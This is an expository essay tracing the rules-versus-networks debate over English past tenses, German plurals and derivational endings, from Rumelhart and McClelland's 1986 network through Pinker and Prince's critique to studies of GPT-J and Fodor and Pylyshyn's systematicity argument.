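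Rumelhart and McClelland's network still got about a quarter of new regular verbs wrong after some 200 rounds of training on 336 regular verbs. They had anticipated the objection by noting that children make mistakes too. Pinker and Prince answered that children grow up, and that no adult is at a loss for the past tense of "soak". They said this was like defending a model of a car engine that does nothing, which imitates the engine's failure to start on cold mornings but can't imitate it running. The comparison is a little harsh, because the network did produce most of the forms, but Pinker and Prince were right that a theory of learning has to explain the adult state.

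### What children's vocabularies show

The network began to make errors like "comed" exactly when its vocabulary jumped from 10 mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones. If children start saying "comed" for the same reason, their vocabularies should go through a similar change first.

Pinker and Prince looked for such a change in the psychologist Roger Brown's records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. Regular verbs made up about half of each child's verbs at every stage, and their share did not rise consistently before the errors began. A burst of new words did not always precede the errors either. The speech the children heard also did not resemble the training schedule. While Eve was making these errors, 43% of the different verbs her parents used were regular, and they used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones.

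Plurals are a simpler example of the same point. Nearly all English nouns are regular, including the common ones, so no child starts out with mostly irregular plurals. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings, starting at two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

A much larger study by Marcus and colleagues in 1992 supports the objection. Children overregularized at a low and roughly steady rate from age two into the school years, and the rate did not vary with the number or proportion of regular verbs in their vocabulary or their parents' speech. The errors began at about the time children stopped saying things like "yesterday I walk" and started reliably marking regular verbs for the past.

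This is strong evidence against Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of the dip, but it is not yet evidence for a rule. Pinker and Prince themselves thought the most likely cause was that a small child has not yet matched "came" with "come", and so has no pairs to learn a pattern from. That explanation fits a network as well as a rule, because Rumelhart and McClelland supplied their network with the pairs.

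Pinker and Prince also showed that the dip does not favour networks over rules. They sketched a simple program that generates candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets them compete. In their example, the score for "speaked" rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the program is given more regular verbs, passing the irregular form's score of 0.75. The program then gets wrong a verb it used to get right, as the network does. Both are sensitive to how many verbs share a pattern, which is enough to produce the error.

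Errors like "ated" distinguish the two accounts better. The network tends to produce them because it blends "ate" with the regular ending. Pinker and Prince argued that children make them because they have mistaken "ate" for the basic form of the verb. Children also say "wenting" and "thoughting", which contain no regular past-tense ending that could have been blended with "went" or "thought". When Kuczaj gave children the basic form in a sentence with "will" before asking for the past tense, errors like "ated" almost disappeared. The network tended to produce them even though it always received the basic form.

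### Hidden layers and better codes

Some readers took the critique to mean that no network could learn the past tense. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, an open letter to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince (1988) replied that they "never claimed that pattern associators cannot learn the past tense rule". They were asking, they wrote, how children in fact learn it. But they did predict that other networks would fail in the same ways if those networks linked the sound features of the stem to those of the past tense. They already had one example, a network built by Egedi and Sproat with an extra layer of units, a different learning procedure and a different code. Its successes and failures were almost the same as those of the network they had criticized.

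Harnad replied in AIList Digest's *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988) that he still found the paper ambiguous and that two failed networks were not many tries. He held that a statistical learner with a decent sample ought to discover the regular ending, since it works for most verbs. Pinker and Prince had called this an interesting claim and asked for a demonstration.

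The networks of the next few years all used hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. These units let a network respond to combinations of features that a simple pattern associator cannot use. A learning procedure called back-propagation adjusts them by passing the output error back through the network.

Plunkett and Marchman addressed the vocabulary jump. In *U-Shaped Learning and Frequency Effects in a Multi-Layered Perceptron* (1991), they trained networks on artificial verbs, some of which took an ending while others changed a vowel, stayed the same or had an arbitrary past tense. The vocabulary never grew, but the networks still got particular verbs right, then wrong, then right again, because the different kinds of verb competed for the same weights. In *From Rote Learning to System Building* (1993), they started with 20 verbs and gradually enlarged the set to 500. The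 networks learned the first verbs by rote and began to extend the regular ending to new verbs only once the vocabulary was large enough.

So a network's accuracy on irregular verbs can dip without a sudden increase in regular verbs, and the crudest part of the objection no longer holds. In the 1993 model, however, the dip still depends on vocabulary size, and Marcus and colleagues found no such link in children.

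In *Implementations Are Not Conceptualizations* (1991), MacWhinney and Leinbach replaced the triples with a template that gives each sound in a word its own slot, which preserves the order of the sounds. They also tried to train their network on verbs in proportion to how often people use them. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (Bullinaria, 1994) reports that the network still had not learned all the rare irregular verbs after 24,000 passes through the training set.

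Ling and Marinov then defended the symbolic side in *Answering the Connectionist Challenge* (1993), which introduced the Symbolic Pattern Associator, a program that learns decision trees. Each tree tests which sound is in a certain slot, then either tests another slot or outputs a sound. In a comparison Ling published in 1994, the program did much better on new verbs than a network of MacWhinney and Leinbach's type.

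Bullinaria thought that Ling had chosen a weak network for comparison, and built a stronger one from a network for reading aloud. It moves a window 13 sounds wide along the verb and at each step outputs the sound that corresponds to the middle of the window. The window has a separate unit for each possible sound in each position, and the network has 300 hidden units. Two blank markers at the end of every stem leave room for an ending. The same weights handle a k wherever it occurs in a word, so the network does not have to learn about k separately for each place in the word. Bullinaria suggested that this accounts for most of the improvement.

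The data were 1,389 English verbs, 136 of them irregular. When all three systems trained on regular verbs only, they got these percentages of new regular verbs right:

| Regular verbs in training | Bullinaria's network | Symbolic learner | Network of MacWhinney and Leinbach's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.3 | 55.4 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 83.6 | 72.9 | 34.6 |
| 300 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 59.8 |
| 500 | 99.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 |
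| 1,000 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 92.0 |

This is more or less the demonstration that Pinker and Prince had asked Harnad for. A network that starts with no rule for the ending can learn to apply it correctly to every new regular verb in a test of 253. The conditions were favorable, since this network had never been exposed to an irregular verb.

When trained on 500 regular and irregular verbs, Bullinaria's network got 89.5% of new regular verbs right, against 82.4% for Ling's symbolic learner and 60.3% for the older network. Across all new verbs, Bullinaria's network averaged 82.9% and Ling's program reached 82.8% with a better template, so the two did about equally well on this test. Doubling the training set raised Bullinaria's score on new regular verbs only to about 92%. People may make some of the remaining errors too, such as giving a new verb an irregular form because it rhymes with an irregular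 verb.

Better encoding therefore removed several of the 1988 objections. A code that preserves order represents "albal" and "albalbal" differently. Bullinaria's network always outputs the most active sound, so it never fails to give a response, and it makes errors on far fewer regular verbs.

Adding hidden layers doesn't answer the objection about "ring" and "wring". Bullinaria's network, like Rumelhart and McClelland's, receives only the sound of a verb, and these two sound the same, so hidden layers can't distinguish them. "Flied out" raises the same problem. Both cases require information that the modellers left out of the input.

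The objection about variables has lost some of its force, but Bullinaria's own checks show that it still partly applies. When he fed one trained network each sound alone, it copied 35 of the 36. The exception was "sh", which is part of the "ch" sound in his code. Two verbs in training, "catch" and "teach", lose the "ch" in the past tense, and the network's output was split between keeping "sh" and dropping it. Copying was also weak for sounds that were rare in the training set. The network had learned to copy individual sounds, some better than others, rather than to copy any stem regardless of its sounds.

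Bullinaria's network used a separate unit for each sound, so it could not handle a sound that was absent from its training. Pinker and Prince had pointed out that an English speaker who pronounces the last sound of "Bach" in the German way knows at once that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in a t sound, though no English word contains the German consonant. Rumelhart and McClelland's features could in principle handle such a case, because the German sound shares features with familiar voiceless ones. Bullinaria expected a feature code to solve the problem but had not tried one.

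He also trained his networks on all the verbs in random order, regardless of how common they are. Their high accuracy on new verbs therefore did not help settle the dispute about children's development. It is also debatable how much of the "stem + ending" structure the blank markers had already given the network, and so whether the network replaces the rule or merely implements it.

### Whether current networks learn like children

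Accuracy later stopped being much of an issue. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, noted that newer networks solve the task almost perfectly, and urged linguists to reconsider them. They deliberately set aside whether such networks use rules, and were willing to call any system rule-governed if it learns systematic, predictable patterns. Rumelhart and McClelland's network was also rule-governed by that standard, but neither side in 1988 meant the term that way.

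Kirov and Cotterell also questioned the single U-shaped curve, citing evidence in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* that many irregular verbs go back and forth between correct and regularized forms rather than all dipping together. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) objected in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models* that Kirov and Cotterell's network oscillates this way, but that nobody has reported such oscillation in children. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as oscillation. Children do use "came" and "comed" during the same period, but this is different from an error rate that rises and falls as training goes on.

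Kodner and colleagues wanted a fairer test. Children learn most of their word endings from a few hundred words, so the researchers limited training to at most 1,000 words and took the English words from speech addressed to children. They also made common words more likely to appear in training, as they are in a child's life, which made the task harder. With only 100 English verbs, average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 66.3% when they ignored frequency in choosing the verbs.

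Kodner and colleagues then tested whether the networks made the same mistakes as children. Children regularize irregular verbs about ten times as often as they make regular verbs irregular, as in "pang" for "pinged". After full training, one kind of network, which converts words letter by letter, also regularized more often than the reverse, but by a much smaller margin than children do. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, mostly made regular verbs irregular or produced errors unlike any child's. The letter-by-letter network whose progress they followed in detail showed no childlike dip in accuracy, and its errors rose and fell as its vocabulary grew. In Arabic, children go through two such dips with plurals, but the best network improved without any.

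The missing dip is weaker evidence than it looks, because no word in the test sets had appeared in training, whereas a child who says "comed" has usually said "came" before. A network could lose and regain the correct past tenses of its trained verbs without the test detecting it. The irregular forms of regular verbs are stronger evidence, because children rarely produce them even for verbs they have just met. Only one of Berko's 86 children said "bang" for "bing". Rumelhart and McClelland's earlier network had the same fault, giving "slept" for "slip" and "brawned" for "brown".

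Researchers still disagree about how well networks model children. *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the confusion to inconsistent methods of training and testing. The amount of training data, for example, varies widely. Rumelhart and McClelland used 420 verbs, Kirov and Cotterell used about 3,500 verbs in all their forms, and one network for German plurals trained on 46,000 nouns. Payne and Kodner estimate that a child works from 500 to 1,000 different words in total.

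Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, asked whether modern networks have solved the old problems of matching children's development, and concluded that they have not. The journal version, *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, lists three faults that remain after decades of better engineering. The networks generalize poorly when they have seen only a few forms of each word, they too often make regular words irregular, and they do not learn in the way children do over time. Payne and Kodner suspect that these faults are "innate" to such networks as a class. That is a bold inference from a limited range of models, all built to inflect words, although the second fault has now been found in networks that otherwise have very little in common.

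## Defaults and similarity: how people and networks treat unfamiliar words

If speakers form the past tense with the rule "stem + ed", a strange new verb should give them no more trouble than an ordinary one. If they form it by analogy with verbs they know, the ending should come less readily the less a new verb resembles those verbs. So one can test for the rule without looking inside anybody's head, by inventing words at different distances from familiar ones and checking whether the ending weakens along the way. (The moral version would be to check whether a classifier still treats a lie as a lie in a setting unlike any in its training.)

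Under the rule account, the regular ending is a default that applies when memory supplies nothing more specific, so its supporters still expect people to hesitate over a verb that sounds like an irregular one. The account has a strict and a lenient version. In the strict version, speakers never store regular past tenses, so resemblance to other regular verbs should make no difference. In the lenient version, speakers store some of them, which may help a little with similar verbs, but they should still be able to add the ending to a verb that resembles no verb they know. Much of the later evidence counts against the strict version but not the lenient one.

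### Plip, smaig and ploamph

People are less likely to apply an irregular pattern to a new verb the less it resembles the irregular verbs they know. In an experiment by Bybee and Moder, 44% of people turned the invented verb "spling" into "splung", 24% turned "shink" into "shunk", and only 7% turned "sid" into "sud". Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, were the first to test whether the same is true of -ed, using 60 invented verbs in six groups of ten.

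Three of the groups lay at increasing distances from families of irregular verbs, as in "spling", "ning" and "nist". The other three lay at increasing distances from regular verbs, as in "plip", "smaig" and "ploamph". "Plip" rhymes with 18 common regular verbs, such as "clip" and "trip". "Smaig" begins and ends with combinations of sounds that no English verb has. No English verb ends in the consonants of "ploamph", and English does not allow that kind of vowel before them.

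In the first experiment, 20 English speakers rated the naturalness of each verb and a past tense of it on a scale from 1 to 7. The -ed forms of the strangest verbs averaged 4.8, nearly as high as the 5.1 for vowel changes in verbs like "spling". The ratings of -ed forms did fall as the verbs got stranger, as they should if people were using analogy, but the ratings of the bare verbs fell further. Once Prasada and Pinker controlled for how natural each bare verb sounded, distance from known verbs no longer affected the ratings of -ed forms, though it still affected those of forms like "splung". A second experiment, in which 22 people rated all the past tenses before the bare verbs, gave the same result.

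In the third experiment, 24 people supplied the past tenses themselves. Prasada and Pinker also trained a copy of Rumelhart and McClelland's network on 422 verbs and gave it the same invented verbs. The table shows how many verbs out of ten received the regular ending.

| Invented verbs | People | 1986 network | 1986 network trained on regular verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "plip" | 9.5 | 7 | 7 |
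| Like "smaig" | 9.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Like "ploamph" | 8.9 | 1 | 2 |

The slight decline among people was not statistically significant. The network's decline was steep, and many of its wrong answers were hardly recognizable, such as "fraced" for "slace" and "leefloag" for "smeej". It failed when it had to add an ending to the strange stems, though it could reproduce the stems themselves. When Prasada and Pinker trained it simply to repeat verbs unchanged, it correctly repeated 9, 9 and 10 of the ten verbs in the three groups.

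This is strong evidence that the 1986 network does not inflect verbs as people do, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because this network had learned only 341 regular verbs and an adult knows thousands. Prasada and Pinker doubted that a bigger vocabulary would help, since no real English verb sounds anything like "ploamph". Bullinaria's later network did far better on new verbs, but those were real English verbs, so its scores do not show whether a bigger vocabulary would help with words like "ploamph".

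### Regular verbs have neighbourhoods too

McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, objected to how Prasada and Pinker corrected their ratings. People may find "ploamphed" a poor past tense partly because they have never inflected anything like "ploamph". If so, correcting for how bad "ploamph" sounds may remove the effect the experiment was looking for.

One way round this is to use invented verbs that all sound like good English and differ only in which real verbs they resemble. Albright and Hayes (2003) did this in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, using "islands of reliability", which are groups of similar-sounding verbs that nearly always behave alike. More than 300 verbs in their collection end in a voiceless hissing sound, as "rush" and "laugh" do, and all of them are regular. People rated regular past tenses higher when the invented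 verbs came from such islands, even after Albright and Hayes allowed for competition from irregular patterns. The regular ending therefore depends on how the verb sounds, and the strict version of the rule is wrong.

Albright and Hayes took this as evidence for more rules, though it could also be read as a victory for networks. Their program, which they had described in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, learns from pairs such as "walk" and "walked". It compares two pairs that change in the same way and writes a rule for whatever their sounds have in common. It then compares these rules with further pairs to form more general ones. Each rule gets a confidence score based on how often it works among the verbs it fits, and the score is lowered if the rule fits only a few verbs. A narrow rule for verbs like "rush" can therefore score higher than the broad rule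 for all verbs, even though both add the same ending.

They also built a purely analogical model, which rates a new past tense only by the verb's similarity to existing verbs. It missed patterns that need an abstract description, and it rated implausible answers too highly because of a single very similar verb. Researchers still dispute whether the fault lies in analogy itself or only in that model.

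Graded ratings are therefore evidence against a single rule that ignores sound, but they do not show that speakers have no rules. McClelland and Patterson conceded that experiments might be unable to distinguish a rule-based model from a network if the model let its rules strengthen gradually, let sound and meaning influence them, and also stored facts about individual words.

### A default that few words use

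English is a poor language for this test because most of its verbs are regular. A network that extends the most common pattern and a speaker who has a default will both produce "ricked". Their answers should differ in a language whose default ending is rare, because the network would use a more common ending instead.

*German Inflection* (Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1993) treated German plurals as such a case. German nouns form the plural with -e, -er, -en or -s, or with no ending. The researchers estimated that -s occurs on only 7.2% of noun types (distinct nouns) and 1.9% of noun tokens (occurrences of nouns in text). Yet it is used wherever a word has no ordinary German root in memory. Many recent borrowings take -s, as do abbreviations and words that imitate sounds, such as "Wauwaus" for dogs. The plural of "Mann" is "Männer", but the Mann family are "die Manns". Similarly, two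 cadets are "Kadetten", but two cars of the Kadett model are "Kadetts".

In the experiment, 40 adults from northern Germany rated plurals of invented one-syllable nouns. Half of the nouns rhymed with existing irregular nouns, and half rhymed with no existing word. The questionnaire presented each noun as an ordinary German word, a person's name or a foreign word. If -s is a default, people should rate it higher on nouns that rhyme with no existing word, and they should rate it highly on names regardless of sound. A network that receives only sounds cannot distinguish a name from an ordinary noun. It should also avoid -s on all the nouns, since the other endings are much more common. One-syllable nouns rarely take -s in German, so using them biased the test against the researchers' hypothesis that -s is a default.

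They found that -s behaved as a default. The full version of the study, *German inflection* (1995), concluded that mental rules are indispensable.

McClelland and Patterson pointed out that even in this study people did not treat names and foreign words alike, although memory should have been equally useless for both. They also cited later work by Hahn and Nakisa, who asked German speakers about several of the situations in which -s was supposed to be the default. The speakers' use of -s was high and nearly uniform only for surnames. Even first names did not always take -s, since two girls called Ulrike can be "zwei Ulriken". McClelland and Patterson added that two other supposed minority defaults, the German participle ending -t and a plural pattern in Arabic, had turned out not to be in the minority.

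These criticisms weaken the claim that speakers apply one ending uniformly whenever memory fails. They do not support a network that extends whichever pattern is most common, because nothing would lead such a network to produce "Manns". A network whose input also marked surnames could presumably learn to add -s to them, but nobody had shown that it would then use -s for strange-sounding ordinary nouns.

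### The exchange of 2002

In 2002 Pinker and Michael Ullman defended the dual-mechanism account, in which a rule produces regular past tenses and an associative memory stores irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson replied in defense of the single-mechanism account, in which one network produces both. They thought the two accounts disagreed on three factual questions: whether children acquire the regular ending suddenly, whether people apply it uniformly, and whether the brain handles it separately from irregular forms.

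Pinker described a "Eureka" moment when the child works out the rule. In their 1992 study of children's speech, Marcus and colleagues noted that one child, Adam, went from never marking regular verbs for past tense to marking all of them within the three months in which he first made an error like "comed". James Hoeffner went back to the records and observed that the change could equally well be described as a rise from 24% to 44% over six months. Adam's 100% was based on eight verbs. All three children whose records Hoeffner examined took about a year to use the "-ed" ending reliably.

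The evidence for a sudden change is therefore poor. But the dual-mechanism account does not require one. A child might have the rule and for some time fail to use it consistently, so what the child says would change gradually.

McClelland and Patterson cited evidence about meaning as well as sound in disputing that the regular ending applies uniformly. Michael Ramscar had put the invented verb "frink" into stories. People mostly chose "frank" as the past tense when the story suggested a meaning like "drink", but chose "frinked" more often when it suggested something like blinking. On Pinker's account, a verb's meaning should not influence the regular ending. Defenders of the rule have criticized the procedure, and Ramscar used very few invented verbs, though he later obtained similar results with a reading task.

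Even the best examples for the rule are matters of degree. Pinker and Prince had emphasized "flied out", and a follow-up study asked people to rate such sentences from 1 to 7. Seidenberg and Plaut report that "flied out to left field" scored 4.25 and "flew out to left field", which the theory forbids, scored 3.94. People rated "flied off the handle" much lower, at 1.81. Judgments of compound nouns also vary by degree. Pinker had argued that English speakers accept "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater" because they form regular plurals by rule, too late to go inside a compound. In later ratings, people did find "rats-eater" bad, but they rated "mice-eater" between it and "rat-eater". People also accept "sports reporter" and "awards ceremony", which contain regular plurals.

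The evidence on separate mechanisms came mostly from patients. Damage towards the front of the left hemisphere often leaves people speaking haltingly and omitting grammatical endings. Ullman and colleagues described one such patient, FCL, who produced the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones. FCL seems to have lost the rule for forming regular past tenses but kept the memory of irregular ones.

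Bird and colleagues, including McClelland and Patterson, suspected a simpler cause. Regular past tenses are harder to pronounce because they end in more consonants. In the list that Ullman and colleagues had used, regular forms ended in 2.0 consonants on average and irregular forms in 1.2. Bird and colleagues found ten patients who also did better on irregular verbs (37% against 20%). When they retested these patients with verbs matched for difficulty of pronunciation, the scores were 26% for irregular verbs and 29% for regular ones. The patients still read irregular forms aloud better (41% against 27%), which the researchers attributed to forms like "ground" and "rose" that are also names of things.

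The matched lists are an improvement, and they show that an advantage for irregular verbs doesn't necessarily mean the rule is damaged. But FCL's gap was much larger and may have had a different cause.

Other patients, who have lost some of their knowledge of word meanings, have the opposite problem and do worse on irregular verbs than on regular ones. In 1999, Joanisse and Seidenberg built a single network that partly explains both patterns. It links the sound of a verb to the sound of its past tense, and links both to a layer that represents the verb's meaning. Damaging the meaning layer hurts irregular verbs most, because the connections for sound alone push every verb towards the regular ending. Producing "took" from "take" requires the extra information about which verb it is.

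The dual-mechanism side had a good reply. The model's meaning layer contains one unit for each verb and nothing about what the verbs mean, so it is close to being a list of words, and the dual-mechanism account predicts that damaging such a list will hurt irregular verbs. Damage to the model's sound layer made invented verbs harder but did not make regular verbs harder than irregular ones, so it did not reproduce the pattern seen in a patient like FCL. McClelland and Patterson acknowledged that the model needed a better treatment of both meaning and sound.

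Their best argument, which did not depend on patients, was that most irregular verbs are only partly irregular. Of 181 such verbs, 59% have past tenses that end in a t or d sound, as regular past tenses do. "Kept" has the regular t and a changed vowel, "made" loses a consonant and adds the regular d, and "sang" keeps its consonants. By their count, only four verbs, "be", "go" and two relatives of "go", share nothing with the regular pattern. A single network needs no extra mechanism to produce this overlap, because the connections that turn "walk" into "walked" also produce most of "kept". If a separate memory supplies "kept" whole, its resemblance to a regular form is a coincidence, or at best a leftover from the history of English.

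Looking back in 2014, Seidenberg and Plaut wrote that the same factor usually affects both regular and irregular verbs, though not equally. Pinker had written that the two kinds of verb dissociate "from virtually every point of view", and they amended this to "from most views, somewhat". They complained that defenders of the rule explained away each awkward result as an outside influence, usually of sound or meaning. If the memory that holds irregular verbs can also influence regular and invented ones, they argued, there is nothing left for the rule to explain. That conclusion goes too far, because the rule would still explain why people give "ploamphed" as the past tense of the invented verb "ploamph".

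### The same tests on later networks

Newer networks revived the question. Kirov and Cotterell reported in 2018 that their network agreed reasonably well with people about invented verbs. A year later, Corkery and colleagues ran the same kind of network many times with different random starting points and found that its agreement with people varied a good deal from run to run. Even when they treated each run as one participant and pooled the answers, the networks matched people less well than Albright and Hayes's rule program did.

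In 2020, McCurdy and colleagues collected new plurals from German speakers, using a task that did not rely on information the network lacked, such as whether a noun was a name. The speakers often disagreed with one another, and two endings behaved somewhat like defaults because speakers used them more often on odd-sounding nouns. The networks extended the most common plural and did not reproduce this pattern. The old prediction about minority defaults therefore still held 27 years after the first German study, even with much better networks.

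### How a language model turns adjectives into nouns

Comparing answers in this way can show that a network differs from people, but not how it arrives at its correct answers, because rules and analogy lead to the same answers on a regular pattern. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, therefore looked for a part of English where rules and analogy lead to different answers.

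They chose the endings -ity and -ness, which turn adjectives into nouns. Some kinds of adjective regularly take one ending. Those in -able strongly favour -ity, as in "availability", and those in -ish always take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "manipulativeness".

The language model was GPT-J, which has about six billion adjustable weights. It is small and old by today's standards, but its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. The researchers could therefore fit a rule-based model and an analogical model to the same words GPT-J was trained on, and test which better predicted GPT-J's choices on words that were not in the Pile.

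The rule-based model, Albright and Hayes's program, applies the most reliable rule that fits a new adjective. The analogical model stores every adjective it was trained on, along with its noun, instead of forming rules. Given a new adjective, it adds up the adjective's similarity to all the stored ones that take -ity, does the same for -ness, and picks the ending with the higher total. Very similar adjectives count for much more than distant ones, so a few of them can outweigh many distant ones.

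Hofmann and colleagues fitted each model in two ways. The type-based version counts each distinct word once, and the token-based version counts each word as many times as it occurs in the Pile.

They then generated 50 invented adjectives of each kind, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They gave each adjective to GPT-J in 12 differently worded prompts, calculated the probability it assigned to each of the two nouns, and counted the more probable noun as the model's choice.

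On the regular adjectives all four models did equally well, matching 89.3% of GPT-J's choices for -able and 99.7% for -ish. These results say nothing about how GPT-J works. On the divided adjectives the models disagreed with one another, and the percentages of GPT-J's choices that they matched were as follows:

| Adjectives | Rules, by types | Rules, by tokens | Analogy, by types | Analogy, by tokens |
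|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Ending in -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows where the difference comes from. The rule program finds that -ity is the most reliable ending after "-tive" and produces "pepulativity". Among nouns formed from real adjectives ending in "-lative", those with -ity outnumber those with -ness 88 to 27, so the analogical model also produces "pepulativity" when it counts each distinct word once. But "pepulative" sounds a lot like "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". When the analogical model counts every occurrence, it produces "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

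Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy. The evidence is fairly good for adjectives in -ous, where the token-based analogical model did significantly better than the other three models. For adjectives in -ive, its lead over the token-based rule model was under three percentage points and not statistically significant. Even the best of the four models mispredicted about 30% of GPT-J's choices, in a task with only two possible answers, so GPT-J may well do something that none of them captures. The analogical model also uses only the form of words, while GPT-J has learned a lot about their meanings.

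GPT-J might still use analogy for the divided adjectives and a rule for the regular ones, as in the dual-mechanism account. To test this, the researchers extended the study to real words and ten kinds of adjective. They chose adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the Pile, and measured how strongly GPT-J favoured that noun over the missing one. They reasoned that if a rule produces "selfishness", the word's frequency in training should not affect this preference, because a system with a rule does not need to store the result.

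GPT-J favoured the existing noun more strongly when the noun occurred more than 100 times than when it occurred ten times or fewer, for all ten kinds of adjective and with every prompt. The effect was smallest for the most regular kinds. How evenly a kind of adjective was split between the two endings accounted for three-quarters of the variation in the size of the effect. Hofmann and colleagues inferred that GPT-J stores all these nouns and handles none of the ten kinds by rule. On their view, it works by analogy, which looks like a rule when similar adjectives all take the same ending.

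The evidence for storage is convincing, but it does not rule out a rule. Training a language model raises the probability of the words in its training text, so a frequent word would become more probable whether or not the model also had a general way of making new ones. The result contradicts the strict version, on which nobody stores regular forms, but is compatible with the lenient version, on which storage and a rule coexist. Part of the pattern across the ten kinds may also come from measuring the effect of frequency as a percentage increase, since the same gain is a smaller percentage where the preference was already strong.

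GPT-J's choices resemble those of an analogical model, but there is another problem with concluding from this that it works by analogy. McClelland and Patterson warned in 2002 that networks do more than compare new items with old ones. If a pattern has no exceptions, as with the English ending -ing, a network can come very close to applying a categorical rule. The same machinery may therefore work more like analogy for one ending and more like a rule for another. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' idea of a continuum quite well, and better than it fits their statement that GPT-J has no rules.

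Their most interesting finding is that people seem to be influenced by how many different words follow a pattern and pay little attention to how often each word occurs. They asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective, and compared the majority choice with that of each model. The analogical model based on types matched people best, agreeing on 76% of the adjectives in -ive and 64% of those in -ous. GPT-J agreed on only 63% and 50%. Unlike people, it is strongly influenced by how often a word occurs, so 1,544 occurrences of "manipulativeness" affect it far more than one would.

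With 50 adjectives of each kind, some of these gaps amount to only a few words. The rule program based on types agreed with people on 72% of the adjectives in -ive, only two adjectives fewer than the analogical model. The difference between types and tokens is better supported here than the difference between analogy and rules. Counting types matched people better than counting tokens for both models and both endings, and earlier studies of how people extend word patterns had found the same.

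The researchers also tested GPT-4, a much larger model released in 2023. It matched people on 44% of the adjectives in -ive and 40% of those in -ous, which is no better than guessing. Hofmann and colleagues suggested that larger models may rely even more heavily on how often each word appeared in their training data. Two models are limited evidence for this, especially since the researchers had no access to GPT-4's probabilities and had to ask it which noun it preferred instead. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models of late 2026, which may choose differently.

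In a last comparison, Hofmann and colleagues used an older set of people's ratings of how familiar thousands of English words seemed. A rare word like "precancellation" tends to seem familiar because its parts are familiar. Among 2,835 rare words, people rated those with recognizable parts as more familiar than the rest, while GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-J does not build up a vocabulary of words and word parts in the way people do. The comparison is not quite fair, because a language model's probabilities are supposed to follow how often words occur, unlike a person's sense of familiarity. A better test would be to ask a model directly how familiar a word is, as the original study asked people.

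## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Pinker and Prince had objected that nothing in the past-tense network stands for "any stem". Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general version of this objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in the same 1988 volume of *Cognition*. They argued that networks are the wrong kind of machine to explain thought, however well they do on verbs. Their argument starts from the fact that certain mental abilities go together.

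### Thoughts that come in pairs

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. Someone who learned a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that thought must be systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses.

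Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Constituent structure explains it. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, a mind that can build one has everything it needs to build the other.
4. A network either lacks representations with such structure, and leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them, and then merely implements a classical system.

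A classical system, in their sense, works on symbols that have smaller symbols as parts, and its operations depend on how the parts fit together. They imagined a machine that writes "P" whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. It does this whether P is a single letter or a long formula, because the operation applies to the expression's form.

A simple network could also infer "A" from "A and B", using one unit for each and a connection from the first to the second. The first unit doesn't contain the second, even though its label contains the other label. The labels are only there for the reader, and the network would run exactly as before if someone swapped them. Nothing about the network implies that it can also infer "C" from "C and D". Someone could build a network that draws this kind of inference from premises with one, three or five parts but not from those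 with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it obvious that no mind has gaps like that.

Linguists already had a similar argument, based on the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had refused to accept that claim, pointing out that people can barely understand sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it uses sentences of only three words.

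The last step puts defenders of networks in a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) states in *Systematicity redux*. Either networks cannot explain systematicity, and so are not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture, or they explain it by implementing a classical system, and so are not an alternative to the classical theory.

### How a set of features loses the roles

Suppose a network has one unit each for John, loves and Mary, and represents a thought by turning on the units for everything in it. For "John loves Mary", the active set is {John, loves, Mary}. For "Mary loves John" it is the same set, because a set has no order, and the network has lost track of who loves whom. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, traced the trouble to the fixed place that each concept has in such a network. The only way to combine concepts is then to turn them all on together. (A moral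 classifier with this fault could not tell an attacker from a victim.)

Trained networks can make the same mistake, as did the copies of McCoy, Min and Linzen's network that ignored who had visited whom.

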